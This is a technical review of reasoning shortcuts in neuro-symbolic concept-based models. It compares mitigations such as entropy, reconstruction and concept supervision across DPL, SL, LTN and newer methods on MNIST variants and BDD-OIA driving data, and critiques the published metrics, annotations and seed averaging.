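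Remedies can be applied one after another so that their losses don't conflict. For models that use only a few combinations of concepts, the overview suggests training with an entropy term, contrastive learning or reconstruction, then renaming the learned concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, an engineer who recognised the full swap could rename all ten digits without further training.

Renaming the digits would not have helped DPL in the 2025 runs, because the model still used only three digits after training with H. LTN with H alone used nearly all the digits, but its readings in 2023 were not a clean renaming of the true digits.

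### Separating interaction from poor tuning

Each additional loss term adds a weight to tune, and the best weight may depend on which other terms are present. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) uses much the same terms for models that also learn their rules, where tuning has to cover even more settings.

The 2023 search varied only the joint strength of a combination and kept the ratio between the weights fixed, so it could produce a drop like SL's even if R and H don't really conflict. If the entropy term's share is slightly too large, the search can reduce that term only by lowering the joint strength, which also weakens R and C.

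The ratios also rest on little evidence. R alone left the concept F1 near 0 in all three frameworks, so the best weight for R alone is a poor guide to the weight it needs alongside C. LTN's very low weight for C might be unnecessary once H is present.

Setting the weight of H to zero turns R+H+C into R+C. Adding a mitigation therefore can't lower the best achievable score, apart from random variation, if the search includes very small weights and selects for concept quality. The drop from 61.5 to 47.2 shows only that H did harm at the weight used. To show that H and R conflict in SL, an experimenter would have to find that the best weight for H is zero.

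A factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors' levels, could settle this. Each of the three weights would take the values 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, which gives 5 · 5 · 5 = 125 settings. These include all eight combinations of mitigations, because a weight of zero switches a term off. With ten seeds and three frameworks, the experiment would need 3,750 training runs for each learning rate. That is a lot, but each run uses only 6,720 small images.

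The experimenter should pick the best setting for each combination twice on a validation set, once by concept F1 and once by label F1. The first shows what the combination can achieve, and the second shows what a user without concept labels would get. If R+H+C matches R+C when settings are picked by concept F1 but scores lower when they are picked by label F1, the problem lies in model selection, not in the combination.

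The experimenter should then rerun the winning settings with new seeds. R+H+C has 64 settings with nonzero weights and H alone has four, so the best R+H+C score is more likely to be high partly by luck. From the new scores, the experimenter can calculate each pair's departure from additivity and see whether it persists when every combination has its own best weights. The experimenter should also record collapse.

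A much smaller version would be enough to answer the question about SL. It would hold R and C at the weights that work best together and vary only the weight of H. With the same five values and ten seeds, this takes 50 runs. If concept F1 falls at every nonzero weight of H, the conflict is probably real. If it rises at small weights and falls only at large ones, the entropy term was too strong in the earlier experiments.

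## The cost in label accuracy

Some mitigations change label F1 by more than 20 points. The table gives the label scores on MNIST-EvenOdd that go with the concept scores in the last two sections. The 2023 figures come from Marconato and colleagues and the 2025 figures from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

| Added mitigation | DPL, 2023 | DPL, 2025 | LTN, 2023 | LTN, 2025 | SL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
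| None | 85.1 ± 4.6 | 94 ± 4 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 66 ± 10 | 99.3 ± 0.2 |
| R | 79.8 ± 1.0 | 74 ± 0 | 76.3 ± 1.1 | 71 ± 1 | 99.5 ± 0.2 |
| H | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 99 ± 0 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 85 ± 8 | 99.4 ± 0.1 |
| C | 84.9 ± 0.1 | 84 ± 0 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 78 ± 0 | 99.3 ± 0.4 |
| R+H | 75.4 ± 0.4 | 85 ± 6 | 97.9 ± 2.3 | 81 ± 20 | 99.6 ± 0.1 |
| R+C | 84.0 ± 2.2 | 84 ± 0 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 75 ± 0 | 99.3 ± 0.2 |
| H+C | 91.9 ± 3.5 | 97 ± 2 | 98.2 ± 0.2 | 98 ± 0 | 99.4 ± 0.2 |
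| R+H+C | 95.4 ± 0.4 | 97 ± 0 | 98.1 ± 0.3 | 94 ± 0 | 99.5 ± 0.2 |

(SL's label F1 was 99 in every row in 2025.)

In the 2023 DPL runs, the entropy term raised label F1 from 85.1 to 98.1, but concept F1 stayed near 0. The model had not fully fitted the sums without mitigation, and the entropy term helped it fit them using the wrong digits. H+C has a lower label F1 (91.9) but a concept F1 of 88, so choosing between the two by label F1 would mean picking the model that misreads the digits. The 2025 runs would lead to the same choice.

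LTN lost 22 points with R and 16 with H, but none with H+C, which also gave it nearly perfect concepts. A model can therefore learn correct concepts on this task without losing label accuracy. The loss from R may also be due to tuning. Adding C to R brought LTN back to 98.1 in 2023, but the weight of C was only 0.01, which seems too small to explain a gain of 22 points. More likely, the search over the joint strength of R and C led to a weaker reconstruction term.

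LTN with the entropy term had about the same label F1 in both studies, but the baselines differed. Its score of 82 in 2023 was 16 points below the baseline, and its score of 85 in 2025 was 19 points above. *Right for the Right Reasons* took its baselines from rsbench, where the loss for DPL and LTN already included an entropy term on this task. Comparing the first row with the other rows in the 2025 columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a mitigation.

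The 2025 study also reports a label accuracy of 75% for DPL with C, with almost no variation between runs. If the eight training sums are equally common, a model that always gets the same two sums wrong would score exactly 75%. The loss therefore looks like a systematic error on particular sums rather than a general decline.

### When the metric creates the drop

Some of the largest drops in the 2025 study probably come from the way it calculates F1. SL with prototypes has a label accuracy of 97% but a label F1 of only 74. The only sums in the data are 6, 10 and 12. If the average includes every label that occurs in the data or the predictions, a model that predicts 11 even once adds a fourth class with an F1 of 0. Three classes at 98 and one at 0 average 73.5, close to the reported 74. *Right for the Right Reasons* instead attributes the low F1 to the training objectives of SL and LTN, which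 tolerate occasional errors.

The same paper's results for abductive learning show a more extreme case. Training on a few labelled digits and altered copies of them raised concept F1 from 3 to 93 and label accuracy from 70% to 90%, yet label F1 fell from 31 to 17. An average that counts every sum equally would be 17 if three sums had an F1 of about 95 and 14 had an F1 of 0. This kind of average favours the three-digit shortcut, which can only produce 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. A model that can read all ten digits makes scattered errors, so it sometimes predicts sums that never occur in the data, and each of those sums adds an F1 of 0 to the average.

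DPL with C has an F1 of 84 at an accuracy of 75%, which this kind of average is very unlikely to produce. The paper's table probably mixes two ways of averaging, so accuracy is safer for comparing its rows.

### Why SL's label score barely moves

SL's separate label layer is a network with 50 hidden units that takes the extractor's raw scores for all ten values of each digit. If a mitigation changes which digit gets the highest score, this network can adjust and still predict the right sum. For example, two images may both score highest for "6", while one has "4" in second place and the other "8". The model reports the same concept for both images, but the label network can distinguish them.

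SL's labels therefore depend on the concept scores but not necessarily on the reported concepts. The 2023 result for R+C, in which SL misread four digits but had a label F1 of 99.3, shows this. The training sums link the other eight digits to the annotated 4 and 9 in four chains: 4–6–0, 4–8–2, 9–1–5 and 9–3–7. If SL read the 4 and 9 correctly, any misreading makes at least one of the two sums in its chain wrong. The four misread digits must lie in at least two chains, so adding up the reported digits would give the wrong answer for at least two of the eight sums.

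A model can also learn most of the concepts but fail to predict the labels. On Kand-Logic, *Right for the Right Reasons* pretrained SL on a few labelled objects and kept supervising it with them during training. Its concept F1 was 87, but its label network hadn't learned the rule. Its label F1 was 33, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer when half the examples are positive.

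An engineer can check for this without concept labels by applying the rules to the reported concepts and comparing the result with the predicted label. If the two often disagree, the reported concepts don't explain the label, but agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues used only DPL on BDD-OIA's dashcam frames, because it is the only one of the three frameworks that guarantees compliance with the rules. An object detector and a pretrained layer turned each frame into 2,048 numbers. A single network predicted all 21 concepts from those numbers, so the extractor was not disentangled.

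They added two reference models. For the first, they trained the extractor on all the concept annotations, froze it, and used DPL only to derive the actions. The second is CBM-AUC, a concept bottleneck model by Sawada and Nakamura that learns extra concepts without annotations and predicts the actions with a linear layer. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
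|---|---|---|
| DPL | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| DPL with H | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| DPL with C | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| DPL with C+H | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Concepts trained separately, then DPL | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

The entropy term costs nothing here. It adds 9 points of concept F1 and slightly improves the labels. Concept supervision adds 21 points of concept F1 and costs 3.2 points of label F1. (Prototypes cost far more in the 2025 study, where DPL's label F1 on this dataset fell from 61 to 41.)

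When the action labels have no influence on the concepts, as in the separately trained model, the rules predict the actions with a label F1 of 64.8. Training on concepts and labels together raises label F1 by 3.4 points, with almost the same concept F1. This gain could be harmless, if joint training moved the errors to concepts that matter less for the actions, or it could come from a shortcut, if the network used poorly annotated concepts to pass on information about the action. Average scores can't distinguish these explanations, but scores for individual concepts might.

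CBM-AUC beats DPL with C on both measures. However, its extra concepts can carry information that the 21 annotated ones lack, so its actions don't have to follow from the annotated concepts. Its predictions could also break the rules, for example by including both "stop" and "move forward".

The 2023 paper also shows a confusion matrix for each action on the training frames, using combinations of concepts instead of single values. For example, seven combinations of a green light, moving traffic ahead and a clear road justify moving forward. For some actions, plain DPL predicts the same combination for every true one. With concept supervision, the predictions lie much closer to the diagonal, except for left turns, where they still collapse.

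### What is wrong with the left-turn annotations

Under the rules, a car can turn left if it is in a left-turn lane, has a green light for the turn, or follows a car that is turning left, provided nothing blocks the turn. In the frames where Marconato and colleagues found no justification for the turn, the annotations mark all three reasons as absent. No model can satisfy both the label loss and the concept loss on these frames.

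A short calculation shows which one wins. Let $u$ be the probability that the model gives to all three reasons being absent, and suppose that nothing blocks the turn. If $\lambda$ is the weight of concept supervision, the loss for the frame is

$$-\log(1-u) - \lambda \log u,$$

which is lowest at $u = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The left turn then has probability $1/(1+\lambda)$. For the three weights in the 2023 search, 0.1, 1 and 5, this is 91%, 50% and 17%. The network also can't know which frames lack annotations, so it may learn to miss left turns in correctly annotated frames too.

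Marconato and colleagues report that all versions of DPL predicted these concepts as absent. If that includes plain DPL, which isn't trained on the concept annotations, poor annotations can't fully explain this.

Swapped names for the left-turn and right-turn concepts may be part of the problem. The 2023 paper lists 154 frames with a left-turn lane, 885 with a green light for left turns and 365 with a car ahead turning left. *Right for the Right Reasons* lists matching counts of 115, 629 and 270, about 70% of these, as one would expect from a table that covers only the training frames. But it assigns these counts to *right* turns, and lists 4,303, 2,796 and 1,563 frames for left turns. If its names are correct and the 2023 rules used the swapped names, the rule for left turns tested for the reasons for right turns, which alone would produce many left turns without a justification. The mismatch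 could also be just an error in one of the tables, and neither paper discusses it. Both tables also list riders as obstacles in over 20 times as many frames as cars, which seems unlikely for city traffic.

*Right for the Right Reasons* describes further problems:

- Some frames have both "move forward" and "stop" as labels, although the rules exclude this.
- Some annotations depend on earlier frames, for example when a rider who caused a stop is already far away.
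- Annotators marked pedestrians only if they were the reason for stopping. In one example, people are crossing at a red light, and the annotation says that there is no pedestrian.

The last problem is serious for concept supervision because it trains the extractor to ignore pedestrians at red lights. An ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights needs to detect pedestrians there.

### Other causes of a drop

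Loss terms can compete even when the annotations are correct. In the 2025 study's Kand-Logic experiments, some models were pretrained on a few labelled objects. Further concept supervision during the main training lowered their label F1 from 80 to 50 in DPL, from 76 to 33 in SL and from 74 to 39 in LTN, and concept F1 did not improve in any of them. Annotation errors are an unlikely explanation because Kand-Logic's images are computer-generated.

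The entropy term conflicts severely with the uneven distribution of concepts in BDD-OIA, where annotators marked a pedestrian in only 0.7% of the training frames. With the concept frequencies listed in the 2025 paper, a model that reproduced every annotation would have an entropy penalty of 0.56, almost as high as the penalty for the three-digit shortcut on MNIST-EvenOdd.

The term still helped on BDD-OIA, perhaps because a concept that the model never reports has an F1 of 0. Reporting such concepts more often can raise the score even if the target frequency is far too high. The real frequencies would be a better target where they can be estimated. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a 2025 method by Tsamoura and colleagues that similarly makes the extractor's predictions match the known frequencies of the concept values.

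Model selection affects the reported loss in label accuracy. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues picked the runs with the best label F1 on the validation set, so the loss of 3.2 points is close to the smallest their search could find. A higher weight might have improved the concepts further but lowered label F1 more. Publishing the label and concept scores for every weight would let readers choose their own trade-off.

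### When a lower label score is worth accepting

The shortcut gives a model some advantage in label accuracy on familiar data. The three-digit map on MNIST-EvenOdd assigns the same value to 4 and 9, to 3 and 8, and to 1 and 7. The digits in each pair look similar in sloppy handwriting. A model that has learned the real digits gets the sum wrong whenever it confuses them, while the same confusion doesn't change the sum under the map.

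The 84 ordered digit pairs withheld from training give a fairer comparison. Every shortcut on this task raises 0, 2 and 4 by some amount $k$ and lowers 6 and 8 by $k$. It also raises 1 and 3 by some amount $m$ and lowers 5, 7 and 9 by $m$. A sum stays correct only if the two changes cancel. For a model that derives the sum from its concepts and makes no other errors, counting the pairs gives these accuracies:

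| What the model has learned | Training pairs | Withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The intended reading | 100% | 100% |
| Every digit except the 7 | 88% | 80% |
| A shortcut with $k = m$, such as the full swap | 100% | 40% |
| A shortcut with only the even or only the odd digits right | 100% | 25% |
| Any other shortcut, such as the three-digit map | 100% | 10% |

DPL with H misread every digit in 2023, so if it had learned one of these shortcuts, it would get at most 40% of the withheld pairs right. The H+C run in the 2023 confusion matrix misread only the 7, which corresponds to 80%. For anyone who expects new pairs, gaining at least 40 points on them is worth losing 6 points of label F1.

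Even with perfect concepts, SL's label accuracy could hardly exceed 8% here, because 77 of the 84 withheld pairs have sums that never occur in training, and its label network has never learned to predict them. Replacing the label network with the rules would remove this limit.

These figures are calculated, because neither study reports separate label scores for the withheld pairs. The closest measurement is the 2024 ambulance test on SDD-OIA, which did not compare mitigations. The 2026 overview mentions a newer method, NeSyDM, which uses a diffusion model as its concept extractor and matches or beats an earlier ensemble method on out-of-distribution concept accuracy. The overview gives no label scores for that comparison.

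BDD-OIA has no out-of-distribution data, so the choice depends on what the model is for. If it only has to choose among the four actions, under the same rules and on similar roads, DPL with H is the best option in the table and needs no annotations. If people will read the concepts as explanations or engineers will use them in new rules, gaining 21 points of concept F1 is worth losing 3.2 points of label F1. Before the model could be used in an ambulance, however, someone would have to annotate the pedestrians at red lights.

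## Differences between frameworks and between random seeds

DPL, SL and LTN share definite shortcuts, yet the same mitigation can succeed in one and fail in another. In 2023 experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, the entropy term with two labelled digits (H+C) gave LTN nearly perfect concepts but left SL below 50. With reconstruction and the same labels (R+C), SL did best and the other two stayed near 0. The proof that the frameworks share these shortcuts applies only to extractors that commit to one reading and training that has reached an optimum, so frameworks can still differ in how they treat undecided readings and in the path training takes.

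### Blends of two shortcuts

Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. One reading of a frame reports only the light, another only the pedestrian, and a model blends them with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Both readings satisfy the rule, so in probabilistic logic the blend satisfies it with probability 1. LTN works with two separate truth degrees, $\lambda$ for the light and $1-\lambda$ for the pedestrian, and its "or" gives

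$$\lambda + (1-\lambda) - \lambda(1-\lambda) = 1 - \lambda + \lambda^2.$$

This value is 0.75 for an even blend and reaches 1 only if $\lambda$ is 0 or 1. Marconato and colleagues use this example to prove that blends of optimal readings are not always optimal in LTN.

In practice, however, the example doesn't distinguish LTN from DPL and SL. DPL and SL predict each concept independently, so they can't represent "exactly one of the two". With independent probabilities of one half each, the chance of at least one is also 0.75.

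The frameworks can differ when the light is certain and only the pedestrian is in doubt. DPL then gives "stop" probability 1, whatever $\lambda$ is. LTN also gives 1 if the rule is written as "light or pedestrian". If the rule instead lists the three cases that require a stop (light only, pedestrian only, both), LTN combines truth degrees of $1-\lambda$, 0 and $\lambda$, which again gives $1 - \lambda + \lambda^2$. Training with LTN would then push the model towards certainty about the pedestrian, although the label doesn't show whether there is one.

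Addition rules out such blends because the sum of two independent readings is certain only if both readings are certain. The differences on MNIST-EvenOdd must therefore come from training.

### How tightly each loss holds the model to the rules

DPL's loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it has no upper limit. LTN's loss is one minus a truth degree, so it never exceeds 1. If a change lowers the probability or truth degree of a correct sum from 0.1 to 0.01, DPL's loss rises by 2.3 and LTN's by only 0.09. An added loss term can therefore worsen LTN's fit to the sums much more easily than DPL's. This is consistent with the 2023 results for the entropy term alone, where LTN's concepts improved but its label F1 fell by 16 points, while DPL fitted the sums better and kept the wrong digits.

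It also helps explain LTN's very low weight for concept supervision, 0.01. Take again a network that reads every 4 as a 6 and let it move a share $t$ of its probability to the correct reading. In the simplest version of LTN, which multiplies the truth of the two digits, each pair with a 4 then has the loss

$$t - \lambda \log t,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight of concept supervision. For weights up to 1, the minimum is at $t = \lambda$. A weight of 1 makes the network abandon the sums for these pairs completely, while in DPL it moves only half the probability. A weight of 0.01 moves 1%, which changes no prediction. LTN's failure with concept labels alone is therefore weak evidence against the labels.

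SL's rule penalty is the same function as DPL's loss, so any gap between the two frameworks must come from SL's separate label layer and its classification loss, the loss weights, or the tuning. DPL leads by 46 points with H+C, but SL leads by 60 with R+C. One could test the layer's role by gradually raising the weights of the rule penalty and the mitigations together until the classification loss has little effect. SL's concepts should then approach DPL's.

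Fuzzy frameworks also differ from one another in how they compute "and". Suppose the network is given a 4 and a 6 and assigns truth degrees of 0.9 and 0.2 to the correct readings. Product logic multiplies the degrees to get 0.18, and raising either one increases the result. Gödel logic takes the minimum, 0.2, so training adjusts only the weaker reading. Łukasiewicz logic takes $\max(0,\, 0.9 + 0.2 - 1) = 0.1$ and provides no gradient when the degrees add up to less than 1.

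In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (July 2026) compared these operators on the same task. On MNIST-Addition, digit accuracy was 91.7% with the product, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. A mathematically identical version of the product, computed with logarithms, reached 90.5%, so a gap of about one point means little. The larger gaps also call for caution, because the paper's own matrix method scores 88.5% in this comparison and 95.4% in another on MNIST-Addition, without explanation.

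### Writing the rules as a matrix

The matrix method represents a logic program as arithmetic on a vector. Each atom (a statement such as "image 1 shows a 2") has a truth value between 0 and 1. The vector $w$ contains these values and their complements, a matrix $Q$ marks which conditions each rule needs, and a matrix $D$ marks what each rule implies. One step of inference is

$$h = \min\big(1,\; D\,(1 - \min(1,\; Q(1-w)))\big).$$

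The inner part is the Łukasiewicz "and" of a rule's $n$ conditions, which adds up their truth values and subtracts $n-1$, with a floor of 0. The loss compares the resulting truth values $h$ with their targets.

To forbid a combination, the program adds a rule that derives an alarm atom $z$ whenever the combination occurs, and sets the target for $z$ to 0. For instance, the rule might derive $z$ when the label is 5 but the network hasn't classified the images as 2 and 3. If the classification as 2 and 3 has truth $o$, then $z$ has truth $1-o$ and the loss is $-\log o$.

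The printed rules for MNIST-Half all take this form and specify the correct digits for every sum, which would amount to concept supervision and rule out every shortcut. However, Takemura and Inoue call these rules illustrations, and the results below suggest that the actual matrices also accept other digits with the right sum.

### Results on MNIST-Half

Takemura and Inoue compared the matrix method with DPL, SL, LTN, DeepStochLog and NeurASP. DeepStochLog expresses rules as a probabilistic grammar, and NeurASP connects a network to an answer-set solver. Case 1 uses the four original sums. Case 2 adds 0+2, Case 3 also adds 0+3, Case 4 adds 0+4 instead, and Case 5 includes all three. The table gives digit accuracy in percent, averaged over ten seeds.

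| Framework | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, sums written as arithmetic | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| SL | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| LTN | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
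| DPL | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The paper concludes that tying each network output to one atom makes a framework more resistant to shortcuts. The possible ways to read the digits suggest a different explanation for the weakest scores. Every shortcut in Case 1 reads only 0 and 1 correctly. These digits make up 41.2% of the test images, so a network that fits all the sums scores either about 41% or about 100%. The matrix method and NeurASP did learn a shortcut in Case 1.

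LTN, SL, DPL and DeepStochLog scored too low to have learned any reading of the digits that fits the sums. Zeros and fours each make up 19.1% of the test images, so LTN may have given the same answer for every image in all five cases. DPL misread even the 0, although 0 + 0 = 0 allows only the correct reading. Something must have gone wrong in the training or the evaluation, so these failures don't show that the frameworks are more prone to shortcuts. All methods used the same learning rate and only five epochs, which may not have suited some of them.

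Cases 2 to 5 don't test resistance to shortcuts. Once 0+2 fixes the 2, the sums 2+3 and 2+4 fix the other two digits, so only the intended reading remains. The matrix method's gradual rise from 68% to nearly 100% reflects progress in training. Its scores are close to those of a classifier that learned only the digits that appear in a sum with 0, which would score 61% in Case 2, 81% in Case 3 and 80% in Case 4.

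The form of the rules can matter a lot, as the two NeurASP rows show. In Case 2, listing the valid digit pairs instead of writing the sum as arithmetic raised accuracy from 41.1% to 97.4%. The printed list also omits a few valid pairs, such as 1+4, but both versions allow only the intended reading.

### Results with a missing digit

In a second experiment, the networks had labels for every digit except the 6. A rule was meant to make up for the missing labels by stating that an image shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 after a half turn. A network can satisfy this rule trivially by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. The table gives the results on MNIST in percent.

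| Framework | All digits correct | Rotated 6s not read as 9 | 6s read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| DPL | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| SL | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| LTN | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| NeurASP | 87.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

Takemura and Inoue argue that a network can satisfy the rule only by recognising the digit, because the matrix encoding forces near-binary values. But a network that is completely certain no rotated image shows a 9 also satisfies the rule.

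The gradients offer a better explanation. Let $r$ be the truth of "the rotated image is a 9" and $s$ the truth of "the original is a 6". The matrix method measures the violation as $r - s$ (or 0 if that is negative), so it pushes $r$ down and $s$ up equally hard. In DPL, the probability of a violation is $r(1-s)$. Its slope is $1-s$ with respect to $r$ and $-r$ with respect to $s$. With $r = 0.1$ and $s = 0.01$, DPL pushes $r$ down about ten times as hard as it pushes $s$ up, and the push towards recognising 6s weakens as $r$ falls.

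A method's ranking on one task is a poor guide to its ranking on another. DeepStochLog did best here but scored at most 1% on MNIST-Half, while NeurASP did the reverse. When the missing digit was the 9, the matrix method recognised only 65.6% of the 9s, against 96.2% for DeepStochLog. On USPS, a set of digits from postal mail, the matrix method recognised 42.4% of the 6s and DeepStochLog 56.6%.

### When the order reverses

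The paper's third task gives only the remainder of the sum after division by $k$. Digits that differ by $k$ are then interchangeable. With $k = 9$, for example, the labels never distinguish a 0 from a 9. A reader that gets every remainder right but chooses arbitrarily between such digits should read about $k$ of the ten digits correctly. This is the accuracy in percent with 25,600 training examples:

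| | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=6$ | $k=7$ | $k=8$ | $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from arbitrary choices | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| DPL | 29.2 | 39.2 | 55.8 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 89.5 |
| SL | 25.5 | 35.0 | 58.2 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
| LTN | 25.2 | 34.2 | 52.2 | 63.9 | 71.4 | 82.5 |
| Matrix method | 13.0 | 30.4 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 61.6 | 63.5 |

DPL follows the expected values closely, so it seems to have learned everything that the labels determine. The matrix method does worse than all three older frameworks in every column. DPL was the slowest, at about an hour per run, compared with under two and a half minutes for the matrix method and 44 seconds for LTN.

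No method exceeded 18% for $k$ = 2, 5 and 10, the values that divide the ten digits evenly among the remainders. If a network starts by giving every digit the same probability, every remainder is also equally likely, and changing the prediction for only one image keeps them equally likely, so the gradient is zero. Real networks start near this point and may need many more training steps to move away from it. The low accuracy for these values of $k$ probably reflects slow training more than shortcuts.

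### Abductive learning

Abductive learning uses a distance function to find the explanation of the label closest to the network's current prediction, then trains the network on that explanation. Suppose the network reads two digits that sum to 10 as (8, 3). A distance that counts changed digits ranks (8, 2) and (7, 3) equally. A distance based on the network's probabilities ranks (8, 2) closer if the network is sure of the 8 and unsure of the 3.

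According to Takemura and colleagues, Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that abductive learning with a suitable distance function has a lower shortcut risk than standard neuro-symbolic training. Their bound depends on the complexity of the rules, the number of examples and the range of functions the network can represent. However, no distance based only on the network's reading can correct a shortcut that fits every sum, because that reading is then the closest explanation.

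The optimiser can affect which shortcut a network learns. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, analyse a version of abductive learning that trains the network on the average of all valid explanations, weighted by their probability. Their model has yes/no concepts and fixed input features. A matrix describes how correcting one prediction changes the others, and it varies with how similar the inputs' features are and how the optimiser scales its steps.

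One of their examples has four concepts in two pairs. Three explanations fit: all four concepts are present, only the first pair is absent, or only the second pair is absent. Training always starts from the same state, leaning towards "absent" for all four. If the matrix slows the first pair down, the second pair turns to "present" while the first is still at "absent". This is a valid explanation, and further training reinforces it. Three matrices with the same eigenvalues, and so the same overall speeds, each lead to a different one of the three explanations. Plain gradient descent and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, also led to different explanations in ordinary training on images.

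This is relevant to more than abductive learning, because training in the model increases the same function that SL and DPL use to measure agreement with the rules. The 2023 and 2024 comparisons and the one by Takemura and Inoue all used Adam, so they can't show how much of a framework's behaviour is due to the optimiser.

Gao and Jiang also prove that, if any two valid explanations differ in at least two concepts, a model can't switch to another explanation once its predictions satisfy all the rules together with a probability above one half. To change a concept, the model would have to pass through a point where that concept is undecided. At that point, at most one of the concept's two values can be valid for any setting of the others, so the probability of satisfying the rules is at most one half. Training with small enough steps only raises this probability, so the model never reaches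 that point. Switching optimisers once the probability is above one half therefore can't correct the concepts, but new labels or an extra loss term could, because they change what training optimises.

Gao and Jiang prove that even on a task without shortcuts, where only the correct concepts satisfy all the rules, training can get stuck in a state that breaks some rules and mislabels concepts. Something similar may have happened to DPL on MNIST-EvenOdd when labels for the 4 and the 9 left only the intended solution.

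### What an average over seeds can hide

Random seeds set a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Published tables usually give the mean over ten seeds, which may not be close to the result of any single run. If five runs classify every digit correctly and five classify none correctly, the mean accuracy is 50%, the same as if all ten runs had classified half the digits correctly.

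The standard deviation only partly shows how results varied between runs. LTN with R+H had a concept F1 of 38.1 ± 16.7 in 2023. Seven runs at 49 and three at 13 would give about these values, in which case most runs would have learned the digits of one parity. Ten runs spread evenly between 12 and 64 would also give them, but then no outcome would be typical. DPL with R+C, at 1.9 ± 4.4, looks more like the result of a single unusual run, since nine runs at 0.4 and one at 15 would give nearly the same figures.

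The results for DPL with H+C show why the share of successful runs is more informative than the mean. Concept F1 was 88.0 ± 6.3, and Marconato and colleagues mention that some runs recovered all ten digits. Ten runs would average 88.0 ± 6.1 if two recovered every digit and scored 98, seven misread one digit and scored 87, and one misread two and scored 75. Only 20% of runs would then have learned the intended concepts. Adding reconstruction raised the score to 96.2 ± 0.2, which is too high and too consistent for any run to have misread a digit. The 8-point gain in the mean could therefore reflect a rise from two successful runs in ten to all ten.

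The share of successful runs also helps in deciding how many models to train. If 20% of runs succeed, training five models gives a 67% chance of getting at least one good one, although one still needs a way to recognise it. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the share. With two successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, and even with ten out of ten it extends down to 69%. The 2023 experiments on XOR and MNIST-Addition, which report the share of shortcuts among at least 30 models, are a better template than the tables of means.

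Label scores don't reveal how much concept scores vary between seeds. On BDD-OIA, plain DPL had a label F1 of 71.4 ± 0.1 and a concept F1 of 39.4 ± 6.2. With the entropy term, the concept F1 was 48.1 ± 0.3. If the plain runs were normally distributed, we would expect the best of the ten to reach about 49 without any mitigation, so part of the entropy term's benefit here is that it makes results more consistent across seeds.

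### Why two papers disagree about the same models

Without mitigation on MNIST-EvenOdd, LTN has a label F1 of 98.1 in the 2023 study and 66 in the 2024 study, while DPL has 85.1 in the first and 94 in the second. Variation between seeds is far too small to explain these gaps, and the appendices list several differences between the studies' set-ups.

| | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024 |
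|---|---|---|
| Entropy term | none | weight 1 for DPL, 10 for LTN |
| Input to the listed network | one digit, 28 × 28 pixels | both digits, 28 × 56 pixels |
| Filters per layer | 64, 128, 256 | 32, 64, 128 |
| "And" in LTN | product | Gödel (minimum) |
| Model selection | validation label F1 | validation label F1 |

The entropy term is the most likely main cause because it accounts for both directions. In the 2023 runs, adding it raised DPL's label F1 to 98.1 and lowered LTN's to 81.9. The 2024 scores are lower than these by 4 points for DPL and 16 points for LTN.

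LTN's entropy weight of 10 could explain much of the remaining difference. Bortolotti and colleagues give a search range that ends at 2, so the value is either a misprint or the result of a separate search. LTN's rule loss is at most 1, so a weight of 10 would make the entropy term dominate training. LTN should then have used most of the digits, but it used only three. Perhaps its readings were uncertain, which would raise the entropy without changing the most probable digit. The wrong sign in the printed formula may also have been in the code for this task, where it would reward using few digits.

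It is less clear which network the experiments used. According to the 2024 appendix, DPL and LTN process each digit individually, but the layers it lists match the 2023 network, which reads both digits together. These layers don't fit a single digit, because the last one expects 2,688 numbers and one 28 × 28 image would produce 1,152. If the experiments used this network, it could read a 4 differently depending on the digit beside it, and the number of readings that fit the training sums would be about $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ instead of 36.

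DPL's concept F1 of 6 ± 8 in 2024 is weak evidence for this. The 36 readings can only score 0, about 33 to 37, 50 or 100. A reading that names the digits of one parity correctly scores below 50 if it also uses those names for digits of the other parity. No mix of these scores over ten runs gives a mean near 6 with a standard deviation as low as 8. For example, two runs at 33 and eight at 0 would give about 7 ± 13. Some runs therefore probably scored between 0 and 33, which could also mean that they didn't fit the sums completely.

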